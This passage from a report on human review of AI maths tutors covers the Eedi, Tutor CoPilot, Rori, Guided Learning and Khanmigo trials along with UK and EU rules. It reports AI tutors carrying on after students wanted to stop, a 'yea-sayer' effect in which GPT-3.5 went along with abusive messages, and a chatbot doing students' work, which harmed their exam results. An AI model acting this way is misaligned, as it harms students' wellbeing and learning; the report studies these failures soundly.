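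The researchers don't give the number of students with special educational needs, and they report no separate results by income, language or ethnicity. These groups would have been too small for useful separate results anyway. If the 74 students in the tutoring group resembled their schools, between 9 and 19 were eligible for free meals, and no more than 8 spoke English as an additional language.

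The trial's main evidence for vulnerable learners is therefore indirect. LearnLM's most common fault was carrying on after a student had had enough, and a student who tires quickly or finds typing difficult may reach that point sooner. The prompt had no instructions for either kind of student. It called for simpler language for students with low predicted scores, but a strong mathematician with dyslexia would have a high predicted score and receive "more advanced concepts" in more complicated sentences. The tutors could correct this only if they knew about the dyslexia or inferred it from the chat. The 74 quotes Liz Cohen of the education group 50CAN, who doubted the results would apply to younger children and thought frustrated students would give up more readily with an AI tutor.

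Eedi says its AI tutor receives information about what students know but not their name, age, gender or ethnicity, because such details can bias a model's feedback. But the 2025 prompt had fields for the student's first name and year group. A first name often suggests gender and ethnicity, so a school that relies on this safeguard should ask to see the current prompt.

### The 2026 trial, and the move away from full review

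Eedi and Google DeepMind began a larger trial in April 2026. Eedi's *Launched* announces 1,525 students in years 8 to 10 (aged about 12 to 15) at ten British schools, more than the 1,200 planned in AEA RCT Registry's *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026). The plan assigned students to four groups:

- 225 would receive videos and practice questions.
- 375 would have an AI tutor that knew the question, the student's answer and the likely misconception.
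- 375 would have the same AI tutor with the student's past performance and misconceptions added.
- 225 would have a human tutor working alone.

Each student stays in one group throughout, which lets the researchers measure effects that build up over time. The main outcome is STAR Maths, a standardised test from another company, so students can't do well just because they have practised Eedi's own questions. Tutors rotate between groups daily, so any difference in results is less likely to come from one group having better tutors.

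Human tutors again review every AI message in both AI groups, so the trial still can't measure the value of review. It can show whether a model teaches better when it has more information about the student. But the tutoring lasts only about a term, which may be too short to show a benefit, so a result of no difference would be hard to interpret. In an earlier trial of its standard platform, Eedi found no clear benefit after six months and a modest one after a year.

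Eedi first promised results for summer 2026 and later for September, but neither company had published them by early December. The delay isn't evidence of a bad result, and Eedi has said it will publish whatever it finds. For now, the claim that supervised AI matches expert tutors is based on 74 tutored students.

Eedi plans to reduce review by letting the AI tutor run independently and alert a human moderator when a conversation goes off track. This would free tutors from reading hundreds of good messages, and the 2025 edits suggest that some problems would be easy to flag, such as a student who keeps asking to leave. A misquoted answer would be harder to detect automatically, because the conversation may look normal to a program that has misread the answer. It would also be hard to detect when a student has stopped typing out of discouragement, because a student who is thinking looks much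 the same.

A separate trial has already begun to use a lighter arrangement, in which the AI tutor starts a conversation after a wrong answer and a human tutor joins when a student asks for help. *Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026) registers this Harvard study of Eedi in 28 British schools, with about 15,000 students planned, from September 2026 to June 2027. The registration doesn't mention anyone approving the AI's messages first. The comparison year groups don't get Eedi at all, so the study will test the whole platform rather than the effect of removing review.

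Goel plans to report results separately for low-income students, which the 2025 trial was far too small to do. The listed subgroups don't include students with disabilities. The schools could add an analysis of these students if they recorded who receives special educational support. This would be worth doing, because students get help on request only if they recognise that they need it and can type the question.

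## Tutor CoPilot, where novice tutors judge the suggestions

Eedi's tutors were qualified teachers, so they could often improve on LearnLM's drafts. Many students who have fallen behind work with less experienced tutors. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested a system for such tutors in American schools that serve low-income families. The tutor runs the conversation and can ask a model for suggestions, which imitate how expert teachers respond to a mistake. The tutor who decides whether a suggestion is good enough therefore knows less about teaching than the experts it imitates.

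### How a tutor gets a suggestion

The tutors worked for FEV Tutor, a company that teaches maths by chat, with a whiteboard that tutor and student share. A tutor who wants help presses a button, and four steps follow:

1. A program replaces the tutor's and student's names with placeholders and collects the lesson topic and the ten most recent messages.
2. GPT-4 writes responses, following instructions that describe experts' reasoning.
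3. The tutor sees three responses, each with a different strategy, such as a worked example, a similar problem or a simpler question.
4. The tutor sends one, edits it, asks for a new version, picks from seven more strategies or ignores them all.

The instructions come from a method called Bridge. Researchers asked experienced teachers to think aloud as they decided how to respond to students' mistakes, then turned that reasoning into instructions for the model. When American teachers compared the model's responses with what FEV tutors had originally written, they rated the model's higher for overall preference, usefulness, care and how human they sounded, but they did not rate correctness.

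Suppose a student working on 3(x + 4) = 21 types "3x + 4 = 21" in the chat. The tutor might get three sensible suggestions: ask what the 3 multiplies, work through 2(x + 5) = 16, or have the student compare 3 × (2 + 4) with 3 × 2 + 4. But the tutor may see on the whiteboard that the student wrote 3x + 12 and mistyped it in the chat. GPT-4 couldn't see the whiteboard, so only the tutor would know that "check what you typed" is enough.

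### The trial

From late March to mid-May 2024, 388 tutors had access to Tutor CoPilot and 395 worked as usual. The researchers randomised tutors rather than students. FEV's platform matched each student with an available tutor almost at random at every session, so a student could have a tutor with Tutor CoPilot one day and one without it the next.

The 1,013 students were in grades 3 to 6 (aged roughly eight to 12) at nine schools in one southern district. All were eligible for tutoring because they had scored below grade level on a state test. About 79% were Hispanic, 35% were in a programme for students with limited English, and 67% were economically disadvantaged. (The paper's table lists only 2% as receiving free or reduced-price lunch, which is probably a mistake.)

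FEV Tutor assigned 900 tutors to the trial, but only 783 taught a student from the district during it. The district identified 1,534 eligible students, of whom 1,013 attended a session. The figure of 900 tutors in some accounts includes everyone assigned. The preprint by Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), also titled *Tutor CoPilot*, covers the same 4,136 sessions, so a different headcount doesn't mean a different experiment.

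"Novice" is also a relative term here. The tutors were full-time, paid staff who had been with the company for at least eight months, and 21 months on average. All had been trained to respond to mistakes without giving away the answer. The results therefore don't show how the tool would work for a parent volunteer or a new classroom assistant.

The main outcome was the exit ticket, a short test that students take without help at the end of a session and must pass to move on. The pass rate was 62% with tutors who lacked the tool and 66% with tutors who had it. The 95% confidence interval for the 4-point rise is about 1 to 7 points. Roughly a third of the rise came from more students attempting the exit ticket, and the rest from more of them passing it.

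That interval may be slightly too narrow. The researchers allowed for similarities between sessions with the same student and tutor, but not between different students of the same tutor, even though they had randomised by tutor. An analysis that allowed for differences between tutors gave a rise of 3.7 points, which was still statistically significant.

Wang and colleagues originally planned to judge the tool by the end-of-year maths test, but switched to exit tickets because few students had spent much time with tutors who had the tool. They found no significant effect on the test. They estimate that a full year with the tool would raise test scores by 0.024 standard deviations, and that confirming an effect that small would take about 16,000 students. The estimate assumes that each extra exit ticket a student passes adds as much to the test score as past data suggest, but students who pass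 more exit tickets may do better on the test for other reasons, such as attendance.

Most tutors who had the button rarely pressed it. They used it in only 599 of their 2,014 sessions, or about 30%. If having the tool made no difference in the other sessions, the effect of using it is

effect of access ÷ share of sessions with use = 4.0 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 13 points.

By the researchers' more detailed calculation, the pass rate would rise 14 points, from 62% to 76%. But tutors with the tool also had extra training, in which they studied expert responses to real mistakes and practised in pairs. If the training improved their teaching even when they didn't press the button, the 14-point estimate is too high.

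### Lower-rated tutors, and the price

Students of the lowest-rated third of tutors passed 65% of exit tickets when the tutor had the tool and 56% when the tutor didn't. For the least experienced third, the figures were 68% and 61%. The tool made almost no difference for the highest-rated tutors, so it seems to have given weaker tutors something that good tutors already had.

The evidence that lower-rated tutors benefit more is weaker than the 9-point figure suggests. The gain was 5.9 points larger for the lowest-rated tutors than for the highest-rated, but the standard error was 3.6, giving a 95% interval of about −1 to 13. If the tool helped both groups equally, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The pattern makes sense, but a company that gave the tool only to its weakest tutors would be relying on a result that needs to be replicated.

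The reported cost of $20 per tutor per year covers only the use of the language model. The researchers spent $1,420 on 429 tutors over two months, or $3.31 each, and multiplied that by six to estimate the annual cost. The estimate leaves out the tutors' pay, the training and the work of building the system, and it would rise if tutors used the tool more often. It is still far less than the $4,800 or more a year that Wang and colleagues cite for coaching one teacher.

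### What changed in the tutors' messages

Tutors and students exchanged more than 350,000 messages, including about 241,000 from tutors. To sort the tutors' messages by strategy, the researchers had GPT-4 label 3,000 of them, corrected the labels by hand and trained smaller programs on the corrected labels. The table shows the main findings. An odds ratio of 1.10 means that the odds of a message using the strategy were 10% higher among tutors with the tool.

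| What the tutor does | Share of tutors' messages | Odds ratio | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the student to explain | 3% | 1.10 | Yes |
| Asks a question to guide thinking | 4% | 1.06 | Depends on the statistical model |
| Confirms a correct answer | 13% | 1.03 | No |
| Gives away the answer or explanation | 6% | 0.95 | No |
| Encourages in general terms ("Good try!") | 12% | 0.91 | Yes |

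These changes are small. Requests to explain rose from about 3% of messages to 3.3%. With about 58 tutor messages in a session, that is one extra request every six sessions. *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring*, the Stanford SCALE note that also covered the Eedi trial, gives the rise as ten percentage points, which would take the share from 3% to 13%.

One extra question every six sessions can hardly account for a 4-point rise in the pass rate. The tool's best contribution may have been clearer hints and explanations of concepts, which the tutors praised in interviews. But the programs for detecting these weren't accurate enough, so the researchers left both strategies out of the analysis. We can tell from the messages that tutors taught slightly differently, but we can't tell why their students did better.

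The labels "high quality" and "low quality" also reflect the researchers' judgement. The researchers counted general encouragement as low quality, but in the ASSISTments crossover study it was the only feedback that consistently helped. A tired ten-year-old may need to hear "Good try!" before being asked to explain anything. A tutor can offer encouragement and then ask for an explanation, which may be one advantage of letting a person choose.

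### What a novice reviewer can add

The 18 tutors who took part in a group interview generally liked the tool. They valued its help with breaking down hard ideas, such as the difference between the mean and the median. They complained mainly that some suggestions were "too smart" for the student's grade, so the tutors had to simplify them. Members of the company's operations team and an engineering manager attended the interview, which may have discouraged harsher criticism.

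Simplifying a suggestion is a kind of review, and a novice can do it well. A tutor doesn't need expert knowledge of misconceptions to see that a nine-year-old won't understand "equivalent", and can tell from the replies whether the student is lost. The model received only ten messages and the lesson topic. In pilot tests, tutors preferred the interactions when the model received more of the conversation, but the researchers kept the limit at ten messages to protect students' privacy.

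These tutors were often meeting a student for the first time, though, because the average student attended about four sessions and the platform didn't try to keep the same tutor and student together. They mostly contributed knowledge of how the current session was going. A classroom teacher, or a tutor who saw the same child every week, could add much more.

The tutors could probably spot a wrong sum in primary school arithmetic, but a faulty explanation or a misdiagnosed mistake is harder to notice. A tutor who needs the tool's help to explain the mean and the median is poorly prepared to notice a subtle flaw in its explanation. Research summarised in *MisEdu-RAG* (2026) suggests that novice teachers often struggle to work out why a student holds a misconception, so a novice tutor may well accept the model's diagnosis of a mistake when it is wrong.

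Offering three suggestions helps only if the tutor can tell them apart. Suppose each suggestion has a 70% chance of suiting the student, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the three is suitable is

1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%.

A tutor who always recognises a suitable suggestion needs only one of the three to be suitable, while a tutor who chooses at random still has only a 70% chance of picking a suitable one. But as with self-consistency, one model writes all three, so they may share a misreading of the student, and then even a good judge can only reject them.

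University teaching assistants, who know their subject, make different edits. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), a randomised trial in a large undergraduate course, assistants could accept, edit or dismiss a model's comments on students' drafts. The system avoided revealing answers, which made its comments too vague for students who had nearly used the right term. One assistant added, "What kind of substitutes are they?" Another pointed out that a student had mentioned deadweight loss, a measure of economic waste, without explaining it. Both assistants used their knowledge of economics as well as paying attention to the individual student.

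No published figures show how well the FEV tutors reviewed suggestions. Wang and colleagues don't report how often tutors sent suggestions unchanged, edited them or ignored them, or how many suggestions contained errors. They say tutors varied widely in how they adapted suggestions but don't quantify this. By contrast, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* gives an approval rate and examples of edits for the Eedi trial.

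The researchers stored each suggestion with the chat, so they could compare it with the tutor's next message and estimate how often tutors approved suggestions. An expert audit of a random sample would then show how often novices catch flawed suggestions, which no study described so far has measured.

The tutors may not have become better judges over the seven weeks, either. In a survey at the end, tutors with the tool were no more confident than those without it that they could recognise the kind of mistake a student was making. Confidence is a poor measure of skill, but the result gives no sign that using expert-like suggestions made the tutors experts.

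### Students with disabilities

About 11% of the students in the trial (111) received special education. Wang and colleagues adjusted for this in their statistical model but did not report a separate result for these students. Such a result would have been very uncertain. If these students attended 11% of the sessions, half of them with a tutor who had the tool, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 13 points or more. It would probably have missed an effect the size of the 9-point gain reported for lower-rated tutors.

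*The Neglected 15%* reports on such students directly. Its title refers to the share of American students in special education. The researchers studied two low-income urban middle schools where some students used maths software alone and others used it with human tutors. Students with disabilities made up 27% of the 362 students in Pennsylvania and 16% of the 733 in California, or roughly 215 in all, which is a large number for this field.

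The study was a quasi-experiment that compared existing groups instead of assigning students at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how committed their teachers were to the programme. Human tutoring was associated with more learning for all students, including those with disabilities. While using the software, students with disabilities also increased their practice and skill proficiency more than other students did.

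On the learning tests, the relative gains of students with disabilities "trend higher" than other students' and are statistically at least as high. In other words, the study doesn't establish that they gained more. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so "positive" could mean a slight improvement or a large one. The sample sizes give some idea of what the study could detect. If half of the 98 or so students with disabilities in Pennsylvania had human tutors, the smallest effect that a simple comparison would find 80% of the time is

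2.8 × √(1/49 + 1/49) ≈ 0.57 standard deviations.

That is a large effect for any school programme. The researchers could detect smaller effects by adjusting for students' earlier scores, but a difference in benefit between students with and without disabilities would still be harder to establish than an overall benefit.

"AI" probably means something different in this study, too. The abstract mentions "math software" but not a language model. Adaptive maths software has existed for decades, and it typically chooses the next problem based on a student's past answers and shows hints that people wrote in advance. If the schools used software like this, the human tutors had no newly generated text to check. Both groups also had the software, so the comparison shows the effect of adding human tutors, not AI.

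The researchers attribute part of the benefit to motivation. A tutor who notices that a student has stopped working and gets them started again doesn't need to be an expert in algebra or dyslexia. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* cites preliminary evidence that lower-performing students benefit more than others from hybrid human-AI tutoring, which would be consistent with this explanation. But a research brief described by Langreo concludes that human oversight of AI tutors improves engagement but not achievement.

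Both studies found benefits when people without an expert's training, or with a mainly motivational role, worked alongside software, but neither measured whether those people caught errors. The Tutor CoPilot trial compared tutors who had AI with tutors who didn't, and *The Neglected 15%* compared software plus a tutor with software alone. A trial of novice review would need one group with no reviewers, which the Eedi trial also lacked, one with novice reviewers and one with expert reviewers.

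For students with disabilities, such a trial would also have to record what the tutor knows about the disability. FEV's tutors could tell from a confused reply in the chat that a suggestion was too advanced, and simplify it. But a student with weak working memory might follow each step and answer correctly, then lose track of the problem two messages later. A novice who didn't know about the disability could take the correct answers as proof that the suggestion had worked.

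## Chat tutors whose messages no one reads first

A human tutor using Tutor CoPilot can reject a bad suggestion before the student sees it. Many chat tutors reply directly to the student within seconds, so the student sees every faulty message. An adult may read the exchange the next day or not at all.

### What developers use instead

Developers limit the conversation, for instance by instructing the model to discuss only the current problem or by ending the chat after a set number of turns. Some add retrieval, in which a program searches an approved text, such as a textbook, for the passage closest to the student's question and puts it in the prompt. Filters score each message for abuse, sexual content, threats or signs of self-harm, and block it if the score is too high. Before release, developers can also use red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad output. Once students are using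 the tutor, the system keeps logs and alerts an adult when a filter detects something serious.

Most of these measures guard against harmful content, not bad teaching. The hint that turns 3(x + 4) = 21 into 3x + 4 = 21 is polite and on topic, so a filter would pass it. A model could write it even with the right textbook page in its prompt. The log would contain the mistake, but someone would have to read the log to find it.

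### The safeguards around Rori

*Designing Safe and Relevant Generative Chats for Math Learning* (Levonian, Henkel et al., 2025) tested all of these measures on Rori, a WhatsApp maths tutor that low-income students in Sierra Leone, Liberia, Ghana and Rwanda use in class and at home. The language model was GPT-3.5.

The chat released to students introduced the growth mindset, the idea that ability grows with practice, rather than teaching maths. It ran before the ordinary exercises began. The model prompted students to say whether being smart is a choice, compared the brain to a muscle, and had them name something they had learned to do well and a maths topic they found hard. Each of the model's messages ended with a question, and the chat stopped after ten turns, so students had little chance to change the subject.

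Messages in both directions went through a filter. It first checked for a list of unmistakable swear words, which the researchers included because parents and teachers can understand a list more easily than a statistical model. OpenAI's moderation model then scored the message from 0 to 1 in 11 categories. If a student's message scored too high for harassment, for example, the program removed it from the text GPT-3.5 could see and asked the student to continue more appropriately. The program ended the chat at once if it detected signs of self-harm, threats or sexual content about minors.

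For the red-teaming, 17 educators and designers from Rising Academies, the school network behind Rori, held 57 conversations in which they were off-topic, abusive or graphic. They objected to 39 messages that the filter should have flagged, and the researchers used these to set its thresholds. In December 2023, 109 students in six classrooms tried the chat. The filter flagged nothing in their 252 conversations. The researchers read 100 of these, chosen at random, and found no message it should have caught. By the rule of three, it could still have missed something in up to about 3% of the conversations.

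The researchers followed the public release from February to May 2024, a period covering 8,168 students, 8,755 conversations and 126,278 messages. They investigated conversations in which the filter had flagged a message or an unflagged message had scored at least 0.1. None of the GPT-3.5 messages they reviewed was objectionable. The students' 54,384 messages caused more problems.

| What happened | Conversations |
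|---|---|
| The filter flagged a message that needed a correction | 27 |
| The filter missed one, but GPT-3.5 corrected the student | 37 |
| The filter missed one, and GPT-3.5 ignored it or equivocated | 3 |
| A message scored 0.1 or more, but nothing needed a correction | 8 |

The filter therefore caught 27 of the 67 conversations that needed a correction, or 40%, and GPT-3.5 dealt with most of the others. The true share may be lower, because the researchers don't report a similar search of the roughly 8,700 conversations with lower scores. They call the three failures a "yea-sayer effect", in which a model goes along with what it should challenge. A chat tutor that did the same in a maths lesson would praise a wrong answer.

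The filter also overreacted once, when it classed a violent message as a sign of self-harm and ended the chat. The researchers thought a request to rephrase would have been enough. One such mistake in 54,384 messages is a low rate, but it was also the only high-risk flag in the whole period, so the only serious alert the team received was a false alarm.

These results are reassuring about abusive or sexual content in a short, tightly scripted chat. They don't cover mathematical accuracy, because a wrong sum would not have raised any of the filter's scores. ChatGPT 3.5 failed the check on about a third of Pardos and Bhandari's questions.

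### When a student is in distress

A student who ended a chat with a high-risk message was told that "a real person needs to look at this" and might contact them. Rori would not reply again until someone had reviewed the conversation. The system also emailed an internal team, which had dashboards showing the most recent and the riskiest conversations. The team had a procedure for reporting disclosures such as sexual abuse or suicidal thoughts, but had never needed to use it.

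Levonian and colleagues argue that handing the conversation over to a person is more ethical than letting the model improvise a reply. They accept that cutting the student off is not ideal, and suggest connecting the student to a person in the same chat or to a contact at their school. The human response is the part of the system that matters most to a child in danger, and it remains untested. The field data can't show how quickly anyone would have read the email, or what they could have done for a student known only through a WhatsApp account.

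Finding no disclosures among 8,168 students doesn't mean that they are very rare, either. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 2,700. At that rate, 450,000 students would make about 165 disclosures, even if each had only one short conversation about practice and maths. A tutor that students use every week for a year would probably receive more. The calculation also assumes that the filter detects disclosures, but a student who types "i cant do this anymore" may mean the equation or something much worse.

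Some disabilities make distress harder for a filter to detect. A student with dyslexia may misspell the words the filter depends on, and an autistic student may describe distress in a flat or literal way. In Rori's classroom test, the student message with the highest risk score was a typing mistake. It scored 0.045, far too low to trigger anything, but this shows that spelling alone can change a score.

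Companies have also involved teachers directly. Mathspace's *MiloAI just got safer* describes a maths chatbot that bans a student immediately after a high-risk message and emails the teacher a link to the transcript. Only the teacher can ask for the ban to be lifted. Unlike Rori's internal team, the teacher knows the child. But a student who has just admitted to wanting to hurt themselves may feel punished by the ban, and the teacher may not read the email until morning.

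### Answers from an approved textbook

Rori's researchers tested retrieval separately, without students. They divided an open prealgebra textbook into sections and used a program to represent each section, and each question, as a long list of numbers. The program compares the lists by cosine similarity,

similarity(q, t) = (q · t) / (|q| × |t|),

which is higher when a question q and a section t have similar meanings. It then adds the closest section to the prompt.

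The study used 51 real questions from an online maths forum, such as how to multiply fractions. GPT-3.5 answered each question three times: without the textbook, with a textbook section it was told to use only if relevant, and with a section it was told to refer to. Nine educators and designers ranked the answers. They preferred the answer where using the textbook was optional to the one where it was compulsory 64% of the time, and to the one without the textbook 57.5% of the time. With 144 rankings, a simple 95% interval around the 57.5% runs from about 49% to 66%, so the advantage over answering without the textbook could be chance.

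The search was the weak point. The researchers rated only a third of the retrieved sections as even partly relevant to the question, although 71% were on the right topic. Telling a model to refer to an irrelevant page can make its answer worse, which may be why people disliked the compulsory version. Search programs have since improved, but a teacher who approves a textbook still hasn't approved a model's paraphrase of it. The study also measured which answers people preferred and how closely the answers followed the text, not whether they were correct.

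### Guided Learning in Sierra Leone

The most encouraging trial of a tutor whose messages no one reads first comes from Google. It tested Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini that asks questions instead of supplying answers. Ghahramani reports that 1,763 junior secondary students in 12 schools in Sierra Leone's Port Loko District took part for eight weeks. Students who used Guided Learning finished 0.258 standard deviations ahead of the control group in maths.

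Google equates this gain to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of typical progress. That implies a typical year adds only 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations in its comparison, so the gain isn't necessarily worth more than a year of schooling in a system where students usually learn faster. Gemini gave a direct solution in 2% of its messages and asked a guiding question in 76%. Google's announcement doesn't include a rate of mathematical errors, but if one in a thousand of the 113,000 interactions contained an error, students would have seen more than a hundred.

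Nobody had to approve the tutor's messages before students saw them, unlike in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, but teachers were present. They designed the lessons, set the objectives, led class discussions and moved around the room while students worked in pairs. A partner or a passing teacher may notice a strange reply, although the trial didn't measure how often they did. Teachers also made sure that students used the tool. In the trial, 69% met the usage target, compared with about 5% for typical voluntary educational software. The gain should therefore be credited to the whole program, including the teachers' preparation, rather than to the chatbot alone.

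Students who started with stronger maths gained the most. Google's announcement doesn't give the split, but suppose the stronger half of a class gained 0.35 standard deviations and the weaker half 0.17. The average gain would be 0.26, close to the trial's result, but the gap between the halves would have grown by 0.18. A government that buys such a tool to help students catch up might not achieve that aim, even if every student's results improve.

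The reason for the difference isn't clear. A chat that teaches through questions requires students to read, put their confusion into words and know enough to answer. Weaker students may find all three harder. If so, the problem would be worse for a student with a language disorder, and correcting false statements in the tutor's messages wouldn't solve it.

### When a chatbot does the work

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), by Bastani and colleagues, tested what happens without such guidance. Nearly a thousand high school students in Türkiye practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a guarded version that gave hints, or with only their textbook and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but on a later exam without AI, the students who had used it scored 17% lower than those who had used only their textbook and notes.

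The guarded version raised practice scores by 127% and removed the harm, but its users did no better on the exam than the textbook group. Experts read none of its messages, but they had contributed a good deal beforehand through its prompt, which contained the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes.

A student can copy a correct worked solution and learn nothing, so the harm didn't require false or offensive messages. To prevent it, someone has to decide how the tutor should behave over a whole conversation and then check that it does.

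Guardrails don't make students ask for help, though. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) summarises a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 middle schools. Nearly every student tried it, but they engaged with it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. Only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, roughly what Khan Academy achieves without generative AI. In one review of 36 studies, human tutoring had an average effect of 0.32 standard deviations.

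Asher and colleagues' own experiment, dated 15 November 2026, used a tutor that doesn't wait to be asked. They recruited 400 American adults who could not write an equation for a simple fencing problem and gave them three more to practise. In one, a yard has 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gap for a gate, so the equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. Someone who forgets the gate writes 2x + 2y = 500. What came next depended on the group:

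- One group saw only the correct equation.
- Another also saw a standard explanation, which the researchers had prepared in advance.
- A third group got the standard explanation plus two or three sentences from Gemini 3.5 Flash about their own mistake.
- In the last group, Gemini withheld the answer and asked questions until the person found the mistake, for example about which part of the yard's edge needs no fence.

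The people Gemini questioned corrected 64% of their errors during the conversation. On later questions like those they had practised, they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people who had read either sort of explanation. They also found the session more interesting and less frustrating, although it took almost twice as long. The researchers had predicted that the questioning wouldn't be worth the time, so it is harder to suspect that their hopes biased the result. However, Gemini questioned only 99 people, and a simple 95% interval for a difference of this size runs from about zero to 0.5 standard deviations.

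The personalised explanations did no better than the standard one, and neither reliably beat showing students the correct equation. A school can have an expert read a standard explanation once and then use it for everyone. On this evidence, the school would lose little by not having a model write a new explanation for each student. Live questioning seems to help more, but an expert can't read it in advance.

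None of this was tested on children who struggle. Participants were almost 40 on average and were free to leave. More than a third of errors remained uncorrected after the questioning. A child with weak working memory may find a series of questions about a fence harder to follow than a short explanation.

### Prepared hints and adaptive hints

A tutor could also offer prepared hints in sequence and use live ones only when those fail. *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (Jangra and Muresan, 2025) compares prepared hints, which it calls static, with live ones, which it calls dynamic. In a static chain, the model writes a series of hints for a question in advance, each giving away a little more. A dynamic chain adapts each hint to what the learner has just said.

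One of their questions concerns two organisms, *Candida* and *Trichophyton*. A learner answered "Worms", and the first hint pointed out that the question was about a biological kingdom, which worms are not. The learner tried "Bacteria", then got the right answer, fungus, after a second hint mentioned athlete's foot and thrush. A static chain of hints might also have mentioned athlete's foot, but it couldn't have responded to the learner's answer of "Worms".

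The researchers first compared 18 open-source models using five automated measures, including how readable the hints were and whether they leaked the answer. They then tried the best model with 41 recent graduates, partly to avoid exposing minors to an experimental system. Participants answered about 22% more questions with hints than without, but they rated only about 27% of the hints as informative. Some preferred the static hints for their richer context, while others preferred the dynamic ones because they led to the answer more efficiently. Reaching an answer efficiently does not show that someone has learned the material. The automated measures also only partly matched people's opinions.

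The two kinds differ far more in how much there is to review, as the logic tutor's many situations suggested. Suppose a set of 30 questions has three hints each, and learners give any of five wrong answers at each step. A static set has 90 hints. A dynamic set needs a separate hint for every sequence of wrong answers, which comes to

30 × (5 + 5² + 5³) = 4,650.

At 38 seconds a hint, an expert would need just under an hour to review the static set and about 49 hours to review the dynamic one, and the model might word its hints differently the next day. Learners were divided about which they preferred, so a school with many vulnerable students and a few hours of expert time has good reason to start with prepared hints. It could then save live chat for students whom those hints don't help, and have an adult look at those conversations first.

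### England's tutoring programme

England plans to offer AI tutoring to the students for whom there is the least evidence. In January 2026, the government announced in *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools* that schools would have these tools by the end of 2027. The 450,000 is the number of children on free school meals in Years 9 to 11 (aged 13 to 16) who could use the tools in a year, not a forecast of how many will. The tender in April kept the figure but limited the tools to Years 9 and 10, which leaves roughly 300,000 children if the three year groups are about the same size.

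*Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* describes a plan to give up to eight organisations £300,000 each to develop tools for English, maths, science and modern languages. They would design the tools with teachers and test them in schools under teacher supervision. Bidders had to show how disadvantaged pupils would benefit and how pupils with different needs could use the product. The technology department's tender notice, *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, also required each bidder to work with three or four schools where more than 25.7% of pupils have free meals.

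Eight bidders won contracts in June, though Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026) mentions six British firms, perhaps because it left out foreign ones. *Google no longer helping government develop AI tutoring tools for schools* (Kenney, 2026) reported that Google had dropped out by September and PA Consulting had replaced it. The results of Google's trial in Sierra Leone are weak evidence about the products that other firms are still building.

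"Under teacher supervision" could mean only that a teacher is in the room while students chat, as it did in Sierra Leone, and not that the teacher reads the messages first. Having a teacher in the room would be hard to keep up if pupils later used the tools at home, where most private tutoring takes place. The tutors who told Kenney in June that they feared a lack of human oversight also worried about safeguarding, the British term for protecting children from abuse and other harm.

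Trials planned for spring and summer 2027 should help show whether chat tutors need supervision. EEF is recruiting up to 51 schools to test Gemini's Guided Learning on Year 9 maths homework over six weeks, followed by an assessment in class. Pupils do homework without a teacher present, so the trial can show whether the tool still helps them then. Another trial will compare guided and standard chatbots with no AI in Year 10 science revision, much as Bastani and colleagues did in maths. But the national tools are also due in 2027, so schools may have to choose a product before these results appear.

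### The safety standards

Tools in the programme must meet the Department for Education's product safety standards, *Generative AI*, last updated on 19 January 2026. The standards apply to products throughout England's schools and colleges, though they are expectations for suppliers and not a law in their own right. The update added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Davies (2026) notes that many of the changes reflect what students said in a consultation, and suspects that many tools now in schools fall short of them.

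The standards cover safeguarding in much more detail than Rori's procedure did. Before a school can switch on a product, the supplier should confirm the contact details of the school's safeguarding lead, the staff member responsible for child protection. The product should send that person high-risk alerts within an agreed time. It should look for signs of distress, including references to self-harm, phrases such as "no one will help" and sudden increases in use at night. It should always direct the student to human help. Filters should handle common misspellings and several languages, and adjust to pupils with special educational needs.

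Someone needs to have time to read and respond to the alerts, but no one has to approve messages in advance. If a product monitors 1,000 pupils and raises a false alarm for 1% of them each week, the safeguarding lead has ten conversations to read each week in addition to any real cases. After a few months, the lead may start to assume that every alert is false, which is the reverse of automation bias.

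Several rules are close to what Bastani and colleagues' results suggest. A product should start with hints or partial steps and show a full solution only after the student has made a genuine attempt. It should also report to teachers how often each student tries to get it to do the work. However, the standards don't set a maximum rate of factual errors or require an expert to check a sample of the tutor's explanations. The government is working with hundreds of teachers to develop national benchmarks for whether models are accurate and suitable for the age group, which may fill part of this gap.

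Other rules could remove features that help some vulnerable learners. The standards discourage names, avatars and characters that suggest a product is a person, because students may become emotionally dependent on it. Barshay describes an Arizona district where 6,000 middle school students had access to Goblins, a maths tutor that talks to them through a cartoon of their own teacher. It appeared to reach students with disabilities and English learners, who are often hard to engage. The researcher thought this was partly because of the talking avatar and the speech in Spanish and six other languages.

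Students who solved at least two problems a week with Goblins scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in maths than similar students who used it less or not at all. As Barshay points out, they may have been more motivated, so this isn't evidence that the avatar improved anyone's maths. But a student who reads poorly has an obvious use for a tutor that speaks. A supplier could meet the English standards by keeping the voice and dropping the cartoon, though nobody has tested whether students would still use the tutor.

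### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists four such uses in education: deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, judging what level of education a person should receive, and monitoring students for cheating in tests. The list does not name tutoring chat.

The Act's list probably covers a tutor that marks a student's answers and uses the marks to decide what they study next, because it includes the evaluation of learning outcomes "to steer the learning process". It probably doesn't cover a chatbot that only explains fractions when a student asks. Many AI tutors adapt to students' answers, and England has asked in its tender for tools that show teachers how pupils are progressing. A supplier can argue for an exemption if its system performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if the system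 profiles individual students.

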